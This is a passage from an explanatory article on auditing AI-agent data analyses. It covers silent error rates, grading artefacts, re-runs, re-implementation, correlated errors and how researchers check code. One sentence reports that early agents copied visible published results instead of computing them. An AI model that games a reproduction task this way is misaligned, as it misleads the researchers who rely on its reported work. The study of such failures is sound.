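Later requests are harder in themselves because they depend on more earlier results, so accumulated mistakes can't explain the whole drop. But Xu and colleagues also classified the wrong answers, and found that between 52% (for GPT-5.4) and 69% (for Kimi K2.6) came from forgetting earlier information, using the wrong version of the analysis, or what they call *cascade errors*. In a cascade error, the largest of the three groups, the agent handles the current request correctly but starts from an intermediate result that was already wrong.

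An auditor who reads only the code for the final figure will miss a cascade error, because that code is correct. Finding the error requires tracing the data back to the request that introduced it, which might be a dozen requests earlier. The agents took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request by the late stages of the analysis, which suggests that they explored and checked less.

In a further experiment, Xu and colleagues cleared the agent's stored variables partway through, forcing it to rebuild what it needed from the conversation. This slightly improved later accuracy in analyses that were otherwise going badly or moderately well, but substantially reduced it in analyses that were going well. The small improvement is consistent with the idea that some agents were working from corrupted variables.

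### Astrophysics and biology

Both rates above come mostly from general data work. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, a system built for science, on 18 astrophysics tasks. Fourteen required calculations with CAMB, a program that predicts features of the radiation left over from the early universe. They scored the agent by comparing the settings in its code with the correct settings, and the resulting curve with a reference curve. CMBAgent scored 0.85 out of 1 on average with access to CAMB's documentation, and close to zero without it. The main failure was code that ran and produced a plausible but inaccurate curve.

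The other four tasks were closer to open research, and CMBAgent often returned physically inconsistent results without pointing out any problem. One task was to use the brightness of supernovae to estimate how fast the universe is expanding. A good analyst would point out that those data can't settle the question alone, because a bright explosion far away looks the same as a dimmer one nearby. Code that fits the requested model and prints an estimate satisfies the request, and reading it line by line would turn up no mistake.

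Eighteen tasks are too few for a reliable rate. The scores are also weak evidence of how newer models perform, because the comparison system was GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, and CMBAgent ran with its default models.

In biology, an agent's score depends heavily on how much of a study it has to carry out. BixBench, which the research organisation FutureHouse introduced with collaborators, gives an agent real biological data and asks questions with definite answers, such as the number of variants in a genome. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) presents an agent that, in September 2026, answered 169 of 205 questions correctly (82.4%) and 36 incorrectly. The next system in its comparison scored 7.3 points lower. The agent's developers measured these results themselves.

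*BixBench3* (August 2026) tests whether agents can rebuild the analysis of a whole published study from raw data, which average 67 gigabytes per task. It grades 138 intermediate and final results, such as tables of gene activity, against the published versions. A result passes if it scores at least 0.80, the level at which experts judged that the main biological interpretation still held. According to *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for microscope image analysis, frontier models reproduced fewer than half of the results, and scores fell as the chain of steps grew longer.

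Within about a month in the same field, an agent got 18% of questions wrong in one test, and the best models failed on more than half of the results in another. Not all the failures in the second test were silent, since the weakest attempts stopped early, got stuck in retries or left placeholder outputs. Anyone who opens the file can spot a placeholder, but a later script can still read it as data.

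### Statements that experts tried to reproduce

Unlike benchmarks, real research has no answer key, so some of the most useful evidence comes from experts who repeated an agent's analyses. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works on one dataset for up to 12 hours, writing code and searching the literature. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code.

The developers, who work mostly at the company Edison Scientific, asked scientists to judge 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. For statements based on data analysis, the scientists re-implemented the analysis without seeing the original code, and they could reproduce 85.5% of these statements. The figure was 82.1% for statements from the literature and only 57.9% for statements that interpreted the two together.

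The published percentages are consistent with experts having reproduced 47 of 55 data-analysis statements. With a sample that small, the true share that experts can't reproduce could plausibly be from about 8% to 26%, even if the three reports are typical. The developers chose the reports and called them representative. A failed reproduction also doesn't prove Kosmos was wrong, because the expert may have made a different but equally reasonable choice.

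The error rate of 14.5% per statement is lower than the 41.8% for DS-STAR, but a report contains many statements. If errors were independent, only about one in five reports with ten data-analysis statements would have all ten correct. In practice errors probably cluster, because several statements can rest on the same faulty step.

*When AI Does Science* (2025) separately tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had proposed in radiation biology. One was indistinguishable from noise, one held up, and one had some support but was no better than many alternatives. Three hypotheses are too few to estimate an error rate, and the paper tested the claims, not the code behind them. Both evaluations date from November 2025 and predate the current models.

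### How the grading changes the rate

To count errors, someone must first decide what the agent's answer was and whether it is right. Zheng and Hsu examined this step in *Grading the Grader* (June 2026). They ran LAMBDA, an analysis agent using the 2025 models GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, on 153 questions that each had a single number as the answer. One author then read the complete record of every run and found that 72 answers matched the key.

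The automatic graders had to find those 72 in long outputs full of other numbers. The simplest method took the last number in the output, which was sometimes a step number in a list of suggestions. A better method looked for the passage that shared the most words with the question. The most lenient method also had a language model read the full output.

| Grading method | Matching answers recognised | Apparent accuracy |
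|---|---|---|
| Last number in the output | 19 of 72 | 12.4% |
| Passage most similar to the question | 62 of 72 | 40.5% |
| The same, with a language model as second grader | 70 of 72 | 45.8% |
| Human reader | 72 of 72 | 47.1% |

The agent's work was the same in every row. A paper that used the first method would have reported that nearly nine in ten analyses were wrong, when the real figure was just over half. None of the graders accepted an answer that the human reader rejected, so all their mistakes made the agent look worse.

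Even the human reader's figure depends on the answer key. One task was to calculate a p-value from inspection results for two kinds of drone blades, with the hypothesis that the better kind passes 3% more often. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a departure from it at least as large as the one observed. LAMBDA's answer was 0.006, while the answer in the key was 0.012.

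The answer key's value is exactly twice the agent's because it includes departures in both directions, while the agent counted only those in which the better blades did better than 3%. The question didn't specify which to use. Zheng and Hsu consider the two-sided version conventional and call the agent's choice an error, but they also describe its answer as statistically defensible. It is still scored as wrong on the benchmark. Comparing the two numbers can't reveal the reason for the difference. Someone who knows the function can see from the line `p_value = 1 - norm.cdf(z_stat)` in the script that the test is one-sided, though whether that is a mistake depends on the analysis plan.

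Keys and instructions can also be faulty in more ordinary ways. Necula first ran the Eurostat benchmark with instructions that didn't specify how to label the entries in a ranking or write the units. The scoring program marked `CP_MEUR`, Eurostat's own code for millions of euros at current prices, as wrong because it was checking for the words. The condition with diagnosed repair scored 53.3% under those instructions and 76.7% under complete ones, so about half of its apparent failures had come from the incomplete instructions. Xu and colleagues corrected some of the 77 draft analyses for their benchmark and discarded nine others because they couldn't resolve problems such as ambiguous wording or unreliable answers. Less careful checking would presumably have left some of those nine in the benchmark.

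Multiple-choice tests make agents look better than they are, because a lucky guess counts as a correct analysis. Rechtorík, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?*, tested open models from 2025 on two such benchmarks. The best agent, which used GPT-OSS-120B, got 22% and 34% of the questions wrong, while random guessing would have got 59.9% and 70.7% wrong. BixBench also has a multiple-choice version. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) reports that a second language model reads the agent's work and picks the option, so the final choice isn't entirely the agent's.

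Incorrect code can also produce a correct number, as it did with the missing eyes in the eye study. Grading by the final answer checks only the result, although against an unusually good reference, so it misses errors that don't change the number.

### Are the rates falling?

*Integrating large language models in biostatistical workflows for clinical and translational research* (Grambow, Desai and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of biostatisticians at Duke and Stanford, conducted in September and October 2024. Of the 41 who answered the question, 29 had received a wrong answer from a language model that could have had significant consequences if they hadn't noticed it. Typical complaints included R functions that didn't exist. The survey counted people who had ever met a serious error, so it gives little indication of how often errors occurred. It also covered an earlier generation of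 tools, and newer ones almost certainly make fewer errors, at least on a fixed task. An agent that runs its own code, for example, would now discover most invented functions within seconds.

The effect of the model is clearer when the agent and tasks stay the same. On KramaBench, *Fail Loudly* reports that DS-STAR scored 0.359 with GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025 version) and 0.530 with GPT-5.6 Luna (2026). Human experts scored 0.768 on the same benchmark, which is a better standard for an agent than a perfect score. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the six existing agents in the paper scored between 0.221 and 0.610, and the paper's own system, which adds checks while the code runs, scored 0.738. The choice of agent therefore made a larger difference than the change of model. *BIABench* cites a similar finding from biomedical data analysis, where changing the software around the model affected scores more than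 moving to a new model generation.

Nearly all published error rates are also out of date by the time anyone reads them. The Eurostat figures come from the most recent of the named models, but even Claude Sonnet 5 was not the strongest model available by October 2026. A researcher using the best current agent on a well-documented dataset should expect fewer errors than most of these studies found.

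It is hard to say how many fewer errors agents make now, because the tests get harder as the agents improve. Once agents answer four in five BixBench questions correctly, researchers build a harder test like BixBench3, and the published failure rate goes back above half. Published failure rates can therefore stay high while agents improve on every task researchers already use them for. But as agents improve, researchers also give them larger tasks, so the harder tests are still relevant to practice.

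### What a lower rate does to an audit

Suppose a share $p$ of delivered results is wrong and an audit finds a share $s$ of those errors. If an undetected error costs $L$ hours of wasted work and the audit takes $c$ hours, the expected gain from one audit is

$$p \times s \times L - c$$

When the error rate $p$ halves, the benefit of an audit halves, but the audit takes just as long. The first two error rates in the table below are for DS-STAR and for Eurostat with fresh attempts, and the other numbers are invented for illustration. We assume that each audit takes two hours, finds half of the errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct analyses.

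| Share of results that are wrong | Errors found in 100 audits | False alarms in 100 audits | Hours of auditing per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41.8% | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 20.7% | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 4.8 | 80 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 5 | 400 |

At the error rate in the top row of the table, an auditor who objects to a script is usually right. At an error rate of 5%, false alarms outnumber real errors by almost two to one, and each takes time to settle. After forty correct scripts in a row, an auditor may also reasonably wonder whether the next one needs the full two hours.

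The total number of errors can rise even if the error rate falls. Necula's 360 runs cost about $6.48 in model fees, less than two cents each, so producing an analysis now costs far less than checking it. If a laboratory goes from 100 analyses with an error rate of 20% to 1,000 with a rate of 5%, it goes from 20 wrong results to 50. Each audit is then less valuable, because it is less likely to find an error.

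Whether an audit is worthwhile then depends mostly on $L$. Ignoring time lost to false alarms, a two-hour audit that finds half of the errors saves more time than it takes, on average, when $p$ exceeds $2/(0.5 \times L)$. For an exploratory graph that would waste 20 hours if it were wrong, that threshold is 20%, about the silent-error rate of Claude Sonnet 5 in the better Eurostat conditions. For a result that would lead a laboratory to spend 1,000 hours on follow-up experiments, the threshold is 0.4%, and no study described here has measured a rate nearly that low.

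## What running or rewriting the analysis again can show

Repeating an analysis mostly takes computer time, rather than the human time needed to read a script. All three ways of repeating it keep the same data. A re-run also keeps the code, a re-draw keeps the request, and a re-implementation keeps the specification. A mistake in anything kept will recur, so each method tests only what it changes. The re-run is therefore the weakest test, and the re-implementation is usually the strongest.

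### Running the same code again

When a re-run doesn't return the number in the paper, the reason is often mundane, such as someone copying the number from an earlier version or editing the data by hand after the analysis. With analysis agents, another possible reason is that the final script needs a table created by a line the agent has since deleted. This can happen because agents often work in a session that keeps tables in memory. The script crashes in a fresh session, where the table doesn't exist, so an auditor should always start from one.

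Some journals now re-run the code before publication. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues report in *Read the Paper, Write the Code* that the data editor's team at the *Economic Journal* vets each package of data and code and verifies that it produces the same outputs as the paper. The Institute for Replication, which coordinates researchers who reproduce social science papers, does similar work on published articles. Its reviewers run the code step by step and raise any problems with the original authors.

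For most older papers, nobody outside the original team can do a re-run. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, looked for the materials behind 600 papers that appeared in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018. They obtained both data and code for 122 of them (20.3%). Among the papers with both that they went on to test, running the code with minimal further effort reproduced the findings in 62.6%. Adapting the code where necessary raised the share with exactly matching statistics to 75.0%. (These figures come from the accepted manuscript, and the published version has slightly different totals.)

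Old analysis code often crashes before it produces a result. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic et al., 2022) ran more than 9,000 R files from the Harvard Dataverse, a public archive of research data. On the first attempt, 74% crashed, and 56% still crashed after an automatic clean-up of common problems such as file paths that exist only on the author's computer. People wrote those scripts, mostly without running them on a second machine. An AI agent has run its own script, but the script can still crash on a computer with different versions of the same software.

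A successful re-run is weak evidence that the analysis is right. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) examined 110 articles from journals with mandatory data and code sharing and computationally reproduced more than 85% of the published claims. The 2024 working paper from the same project, *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability*, reports coding errors in about 25% of the studies, excluding minor problems such as missing packages. The two figures aren't directly comparable because one is a share of claims and the other a share of studies, but much of the faulty code must have returned exactly the published results.

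When AI wrote the code, a match between the re-run's results and the reported numbers may be even less informative, because in the eye study the reported numbers nearly always matched the code's output. Re-running the code would have reproduced the wrong count of 5,794 eyes.

### Asking the AI again

Language models choose each word, or piece of a word, from a range of likely ones. A setting called *temperature* controls how often they pick a less likely one. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most likely option, so its output should be repeatable. In practice, some variation remains because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which of two almost equally likely options the model picks. An early difference in a script can then lead to a different method of cleaning the data.

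Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much this matters for a realistic analysis. They used 3,718 records of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick and asked for five steps: combine twelve yearly files, identify reappointments, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, fit a regression and draw a graph. They combined six models with four temperatures and two styles of prompt, which makes 48 configurations, and ran each one ten times. (One model, GPT-5-mini, doesn't allow a choice of temperature, so its four temperature settings were really the same one.)

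The regression fits a straight line relating an organisation's reappointment rate to its number of appointments. The *t-statistic* is the slope divided by its uncertainty, and a relationship is conventionally called statistically significant when the t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. Most runs returned a t-statistic near zero, as the human analysis did. But the slopes differed in size and even in sign, and in a small number of runs the t-statistic was large enough for the relationship to count as significant. Runs with identical settings could produce substantively different estimates, even at temperature zero.

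The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that the scripts worked in a few distinct ways. Cui and Alexander found that most of the differences arose while the scripts prepared the data, before any statistics. To identify reappointments, for example, a script had to sort the records and mark every repeat of the same name, position and organisation. The instructions did not specify how to order ties or what to do with the 1.5% of records that had no organisation. Some scripts kept those records in the later tables and others dropped them, and this choice affects which rows enter the regression.

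The study is limited as evidence about agents because it covers one task and each model wrote its code in one go, without a chance to look at the output and revise it. Kohler and colleagues had two agents that can revise their work, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, reproduce the tables of 20 social science papers three times each. The overall quality of a table was fairly stable, with more than 80% of tables moving by at most one grade on a five-letter scale. But about half of the coefficients differed between two runs by more than 1.96 of the original paper's standard errors, the margin normally used to separate sampling noise from a real difference. Both runs used the same data, so the whole difference came from the agent's choices rather than sampling noise.

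Cui and Alexander recommend running any AI analysis several times, with models from at least two providers, and considering the whole distribution of results. That is sensible, but the distribution shows only how much the AI's choices vary, and it may be centred on the wrong value. In their own study, when a model's reappointment rate for an organisation differed from the human one, it was almost always lower. Averaging a hundred runs would not remove a lean like that. (They are careful to say that a result that differs from the human analysis isn't necessarily wrong.)

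Generating the analysis again is a good way to find mistakes that occur by chance, but it often misses mistakes the model repeats, such as the six identical wrong counts in the eye study. Retrying also didn't help much with silent errors in the Eurostat experiment, though new attempts were made only after visible failures.

### Two programmers, one plan

Having a different author rewrite the analysis should reveal more. Drug companies have long done this in clinical trials, where it is called *double programming*. One programmer writes the code that turns patient records into a table of results. A second programmer works from the same analysis plan, without looking at the first one's code, and writes another program for the same table. Software compares the two tables cell by cell, and the programmers track down the cause of every difference. Because this nearly doubles the work, companies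 tend to reserve it for the most important results, such as the trial's main outcome.

In the sleep study, a second programmer working from the plan would most likely get 7.2 hours, and the difference between the two results would expose the wrong filter. Double programming can't catch the problem with the hours in bed, because both programmers would average the same column.

The method also assumes that two people working separately will rarely make the same mistake. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers at the time hoped to make critical software safer by running several independently written programs and taking a majority vote. If each program fails independently in one case in a thousand, a given pair will fail together in only one case in a million.

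Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, working separately, write the same program, which decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After an acceptance test, the researchers ran each program on a million random inputs. Even the worst program was right about 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many inputs as would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

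Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. The specification called for comparing angles at limited precision, but several students compared the cosines of the angles instead. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with rounding. The students made the same mistake because comparing cosines is a natural shortcut. Knight and Leveson concluded that writing a program twice is less reliable than the independence calculation implies, but not that it is useless.

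Two runs of one language model have much more in common than two students, because they share the same training and tend to take the same shortcuts. Models from different companies differ more, but they were trained on much of the same public code, so their errors are probably not independent.

### How much an agreement is worth

The effect of shared errors can be calculated. Suppose that a first run is wrong with probability $e$. If it is wrong, a second run repeats the same wrong answer with probability $r$. If it is correct, the second run is also correct with probability $s$. The two runs can then agree on a wrong answer, with probability $er$, or on the correct one, with probability $(1-e)s$. The chance that an agreed answer is wrong is therefore

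$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{er}{er + (1-e)s}$$

The table uses invented numbers, with $e = 0.2$ in both columns.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| $r$, a wrong answer repeats | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| $s$, a correct answer repeats | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Share of pairs that agree | 65% | 92% |
| Agreed answer is wrong | 1.5% | 17% |
| First answer is wrong when the two disagree | 54% | 50% |

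With independent errors, a matching second run cuts the risk of a wrong result from 20% to 1.5%. With shared errors, shown in the second column, it cuts the risk only to 17%. The runs agree more often when errors are shared, 92% of the time. A laboratory that judged its AI by how often its runs agreed would therefore rate it higher when errors are shared, even though agreement is then weaker evidence that the result is correct.

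The formula can also be written in terms of odds. The odds that an answer is correct are $(1-e)/e$ before the second run, and agreement multiplies them by $s/r$, which is 16 in the first column and about 1.2 in the second. Agreement is evidence that the answer is correct only when a correct answer is more likely to repeat than a wrong one, and a larger ratio makes it stronger evidence.

### A second model as inspector

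Real values for $r$ and $s$ are rare, but one study makes it possible to estimate them. *An Analyst-Inspector Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility of LLMs in Data Science* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system called AIRepr. An analyst model receives a question and writes code and a workflow, which describes the steps in words. An inspector model then receives the workflow and a little context, such as the file names, and writes its own code. If both programs give the same result, the analysis counts as reproducible.

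Zeng and colleagues tested five analyst models from 2024 and early 2025 on 1,032 questions with known answers, always using GPT-4o as the inspector. The results below are for the 239 questions in DiscoveryBench, the hardest of their three benchmarks, which has questions from real scientific workflows. They are for the simplest prompt and exclude code that crashed. The values of $r$ and $s$ are calculated from the published percentages.

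| Analyst model | Correct when the inspector reproduced it | Correct when it did not | $r$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 61% | 27% | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 31% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 42% | 21% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 23% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| o3-mini | 37% | 36% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Agreement was a useful sign for four of the five models, and for Llama-3.3 it more than doubled the share of correct answers. But for three models, most of the agreed answers were wrong. For o3-mini, a wrong analysis was as likely to pass the inspection as a correct one. On another benchmark, QRData, o3-mini's answers were correct 58% of the time when the inspector reproduced them and 66% when it didn't, though the second group is fairly small.

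The models are long out of date, and newer ones would answer more of the questions correctly, but the weakness is in the design. The inspection tests whether the code matches its description. Because the inspector follows the analyst's workflow, it repeats any mistake the workflow contains. Models that describe their steps clearly, as o3-mini apparently did, also make their wrong analyses easy to reproduce.

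Zeng and colleagues make a stronger claim, that reproducibility directly enhances accuracy. Part of their evidence comes from telling the analyst model when an inspection has failed and prompting it to rewrite its workflow and code. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.15% in the analyses that models redid after a failed inspection, a statistically significant gain. Across all questions, however, the prompt raised reproducibility by about 12 percentage points and accuracy by only 1.5, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. With o3-mini on DiscoveryBench, the share of reproducible analyses rose from 55% to 72% while accuracy fell from 31.8% to 31.0%. It seems that prompting can make models agree with an inspector more often without improving their analysis.

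The paper warns that both machines can be wrong in consistent ways, and it has a human analyst check the workflow once the inspection has passed. The analyst doesn't have to read the code, provided that the inspector would have noticed a mismatch between the code and the description, but still has the harder job of deciding whether the described steps are the right ones.

### Rewriting published analyses from their descriptions

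Published papers often lack the precise specification that a re-implementation needs. Miske and colleagues had people attempt one for papers whose authors had shared data but no code:

| What the analysts worked from | Papers | Statistics match exactly | At least approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Authors' data, new code | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Source data, new preparation and new code | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

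(The numbers of papers are fractions because one paper's claims can fall into different rows. "Approximately" means within 15% of the original statistics, or within 0.05 for p-values.) Authors who share their code may also be more careful than those who don't, so missing code may not explain the whole gap between the rows. Still, it is quite normal for two competent people to get different numbers when they analyse the same data from the same description.

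In April 2026 Kohler and colleagues had AI agents redo the analyses in 48 papers that the Institute for Replication had already classified as fully reproducible. The original code for these papers was known to return the published numbers, so if an agent got a different number, there was at least a working script that produced the published one.

The agents could not see the papers' results. A language model first extracted a description of the methods from each paper and made copies of the results tables with every number blanked out. The agents received only these and the data, and wrote Python scripts to fill in the blanks. In early versions of the experiment, the agents could see the results and often just copied them.

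The best agent, GPT-5.4 in the open-source program OpenCode, gave the correct sign for 91% of the coefficients it produced, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". Over 80% of its coefficients fell within the original 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value. The agents took between 8 and 35 minutes per paper on average, and the runs with a known price cost between $0.93 and $7.54. Human re-implementation is far slower, so agents make it practical to check analyses that nobody would have checked before.

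Kohler and colleagues then had another agent compare the original and new code for each table that had come out badly, to find the source of each divergence. The most common source was a mismatch between the paper and its own code, mostly because the paper had left something out. Errors by the reimplementing agents came second. A language model did the classifying, so the exact shares may be unreliable. One paper, for example, did not mention how its data coded political parties. Claude Code assumed that Democrats were `party=100`, while the OpenCode agent correctly assumed `party=200`. Another paper reported an F-statistic, a measure of how well a model's variables work together, without stating which of several versions it had used.

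The paper contains neither detail, but the original code contains both. Kohler and colleagues suggest that, for reproduction, the code rather than the paper is already the authoritative record of what the researchers did. This is a good reason to read the code, and to be cautious about re-implementation, since some matches will be lucky guesses. The OpenCode agent had no more information about the parties than Claude Code did.

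If missing methods were the main obstacle, removing the methods section altogether ought to make things much worse. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026), in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, tried this with 180 studies and five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on each. With the full paper, the average of the runs came close to the original effect size in 24% of the studies that produced an estimate. Without the methods section the figure was also 24%, and with only the abstract it was 22%. ("Close" means within 0.05 on a standard scale, Cohen's *d*, which expresses effects in standard deviations.)

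The two findings may be more consistent than they seem. If methods sections tend to omit the details that determine the exact number, such as how a variable was coded, then deleting those sections loses little. The low recovery rate is also partly due to the data. For some of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues had only data from a later replication, which would give a different effect even with perfect code.

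The model reached the same overall conclusion as the original study far more often, in 80% of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model had read the paper, and even the abstract normally states the findings. Its instructions were to compute its statistics from the data and not to reuse the published ones, but the paper still indicated which answer to expect. For 82 studies that people had also reanalysed, the model's effect sizes correlated moderately with the original ones (0.46) and barely at all with those of the human reanalysts (0.11). Holtdirk and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have agreed so closely with the original findings because its analysis was anchored to the paper.

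The gap between 80% and 24% also has a simpler cause. With only three possible conclusions (support, opposite and inconclusive), two faulty analyses will often reach the same one by chance, but they are much less likely to produce the same four-digit number. To make agreement more informative, an auditor should therefore compare exact figures, including intermediate ones such as the number of rows after each filter, and keep the second author from seeing the first code or its results. Having a different model or a person write the second analysis also lowers $r$. If a wrong figure still appears twice, the cause is usually in the specification or the data. For example, two authors could both get 5,794 by reading a vague criterion the same way.

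### When two answers differ

If a question has only one correct answer and two analyses give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they give the same answer, both may still be wrong. In the invented example above, a disagreement raises the chance that the first answer is wrong from 20% to 54% if errors are independent and to 50% if they are shared, so the result is similar either way. How much an agreement lowers that chance depends heavily on $r$, which an auditor cannot measure for a single new analysis. Agreement would be stronger evidence than disagreement if errors were independent, but auditors cannot count on that, so disagreement is more informative in practice.

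An auditor can also trace a disagreement to its source by comparing the number of rows, the list of categories and a few averages at each stage of both scripts until they find the first difference. In the sleep study that would be the filter, which leaves seven people in one script and eight in the other. The cause will often be harmless. When Kohler and colleagues looked informally at the agents' largest deviations, most turned out to be differences of scale, such as dollars in the paper and cents in the data. Such a difference takes a minute to fix, but someone has to find it first, and the low price of an agent's run doesn't include that person's time.

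## How researchers read AI-written code, and at what cost

Comparing two scripts to find out why their results differ involves reading the code. An auditor can compare a single script with an analysis plan in much the same way.

### Following the data through a script

For every table in a script, a reader needs to know what it contains, what one row represents and how many rows there are. At each filter, they check which rows are removed and whether the analysis plan excludes them. At each join, they check whether a row in one table can match several rows in the other, or none. They also compare the outcome and covariates in the model formula with those in the plan.

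Suppose the researchers in the sleep study also recorded night shifts. They plan to compare adults who worked at least one night shift that week with adults who worked none, counting each participant once. An agent writes this script (without the lines that load the software libraries):

```python
people = pd.read_csv("people.csv")
shifts = pd.read_csv("night_shifts.csv")
people["hours"] = people["hours"].replace(99, np.nan)
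adults = people[people["age"] >= 18]
data = adults.merge(shifts, on="id", how="left")
data["night"] = data["shift_date"].notna().astype(int)
fit = smf.ols("hours ~ night", data=data).fit()
print(round(fit.params["night"], 2))
```

The file of night shifts has eight rows: one for participant 3, four for participant 7 and three for participant 9. A reader could keep notes like these:

| Line | What it does | Rows | Matches the plan? |
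|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loads the participants | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | Loads the night shifts | 8 | Yes, but one row is a shift, not a person |
| 3 | Marks the code 99 as missing | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Keeps everyone aged 18 or over | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | Attaches the shifts to the adults | 13 | No, two people now appear several times |
| 6 | Marks rows that have a shift | 13 | Yes, apart from the repeated rows |
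| 7 | Compares the two groups | 13 | Right formula, wrong rows |
| 8 | Prints the difference | | |

The script prints a difference of 0.03 hours, or about two minutes more sleep for the shift workers. The correct difference is 0.59 hours, or about 35 minutes. The three shift workers averaged 7.57 hours and the other five adults averaged 6.98, but the join counts participant 7, who slept only 6.6 hours, four times. The regression also treats 13 rows as 13 people, so it would overstate the precision of the estimate.

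Eight people are too few for either figure to mean much. But a researcher checking the results would probably favour the wrong figure, because hardly anyone expects night-shift workers to sleep longer.

The fifth line would be correct if the file had one row per person. To see the error, the reader has to open the file or print the row counts before and after the join, so reading the code properly includes looking at the data. The fix only requires replacing `shifts` with `shifts.drop_duplicates("id")`.

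### What researchers say they check

Few researchers describe reading code this way. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who program to recall one task they had used an AI tool for and explain how they decided the output was acceptable. They collected the accounts in July and August 2025, mostly from US universities, and could classify 506 of them. One account could mention several checks.

| Check | Share of accounts |
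|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a graph | 16.2% |
| Used domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |

Running the sleep script shows only that it finishes. Of the 121 accounts about preparing data, which includes joining tables, 26 mentioned running the code and no other check. One respondent used a much better check, making two small data files with obvious answers and running the code on them. The same test would expose the sleep script's faulty join, as long as one of the made-up people had worked two shifts.

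Some respondents said they read the code less as the work grew, and one wrote that "the more complicated it gets, the less I read it". Respondents who had programmed for longer reported much the same checks as beginners.

Respondents also rated their confidence in evaluating the output. These ratings were not reliably associated with the kind or number of checks they reported. The ratings were more closely related to confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match) and in doing the task alone (0.30). A colleague's assurance that a script is fine is therefore weak evidence unless they also say how they checked it.

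The percentages probably understate how much checking people did, because someone who wrote "I ran it" may have looked at the output too. Each account covers a single remembered episode, usually with a chatbot. ChatGPT was the main tool for 61.7% of respondents, and the agent Claude Code for only 1.4%. Running the code, the most common check in the table, is much less useful with an agent, because the agent has already run the code before the researcher sees it.

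### What observers saw

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 professional analysts judge short analyses by OpenAI's Code Interpreter, an early tool that ran its own code. The analysts could see the code, a written explanation and the data tables at every stage. Eight of the ten analyses contained errors.

In 41 of 52 attempts, the analysts started by examining the procedure, using the code, the explanation or both. They noticed a possible problem 31 times before reaching a verdict, and in 17 of those cases they turned to the data next.

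Looking at the data helped analysts find errors that are hard to see in the code. When asked for the five top-rated Nivea products, the tool missed those listed under the brand "Nivea Men". A filter for "Nivea" looks like a correct way to handle that request, but one analyst found the problem by looking through the data tables.

Row counts can also raise false alarms. Another analyst estimated how many rows a merged table of actors and directors should have and found a different number, but the analysis was one of the two correct ones. The question was which actor had worked most often with the same director, so a film with several actors presumably needs several rows. A join that adds rows is wrong only if the plan requires one row per film or per person.

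Reading the code first can also be misleading. One analyst used the tool's code and explanation to work out what the answer should look like, then accepted a wrong answer because it matched that expectation. A reader can reduce this risk by using the plan to write down the expected row counts before opening the script.

Gu and colleagues don't report what share of the errors the analysts found. The analysts were unusually alert, because their practice task contained a deliberate error and they had about 40 minutes for at most four short analyses.

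Scientists who used a newer agent on their own data relied more on images than on code. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists who study how cells are arranged in tissue. Each used Claude Science, an analysis agent from the AI company Anthropic, for about an hour on their own microscope images. An early step in such an analysis is *segmentation*, in which software outlines each cell. Later results, such as the number of immune cells near a tumour, depend on those outlines.

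Hugie and colleagues recorded the sessions and noted what the ten biologists consulted when they assessed the agent's work. The biologists consulted images 101 times, the agent's written explanations 50 times, plots and tables 33 times, and code 31 times. Two never consulted the code. All ten said they wouldn't trust a result they couldn't see, even with a full explanation and the code.

That position is sensible for segmentation, because only the image, not the script, can show whether the outlines follow real cells. An image is much less useful for finding a join that duplicates rows in a later table.

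Even a specialist looking at the right image can mistake an error for a real feature of the tissue. In one case, an agent chose a segmentation method that didn't suit the tissue, which made some cells appear unusually large. A doctoral researcher noticed them but attributed their size to the type of tissue. The choice of method should be visible in the code, but only a reader who knew which methods suit which tissue would have objected to it.

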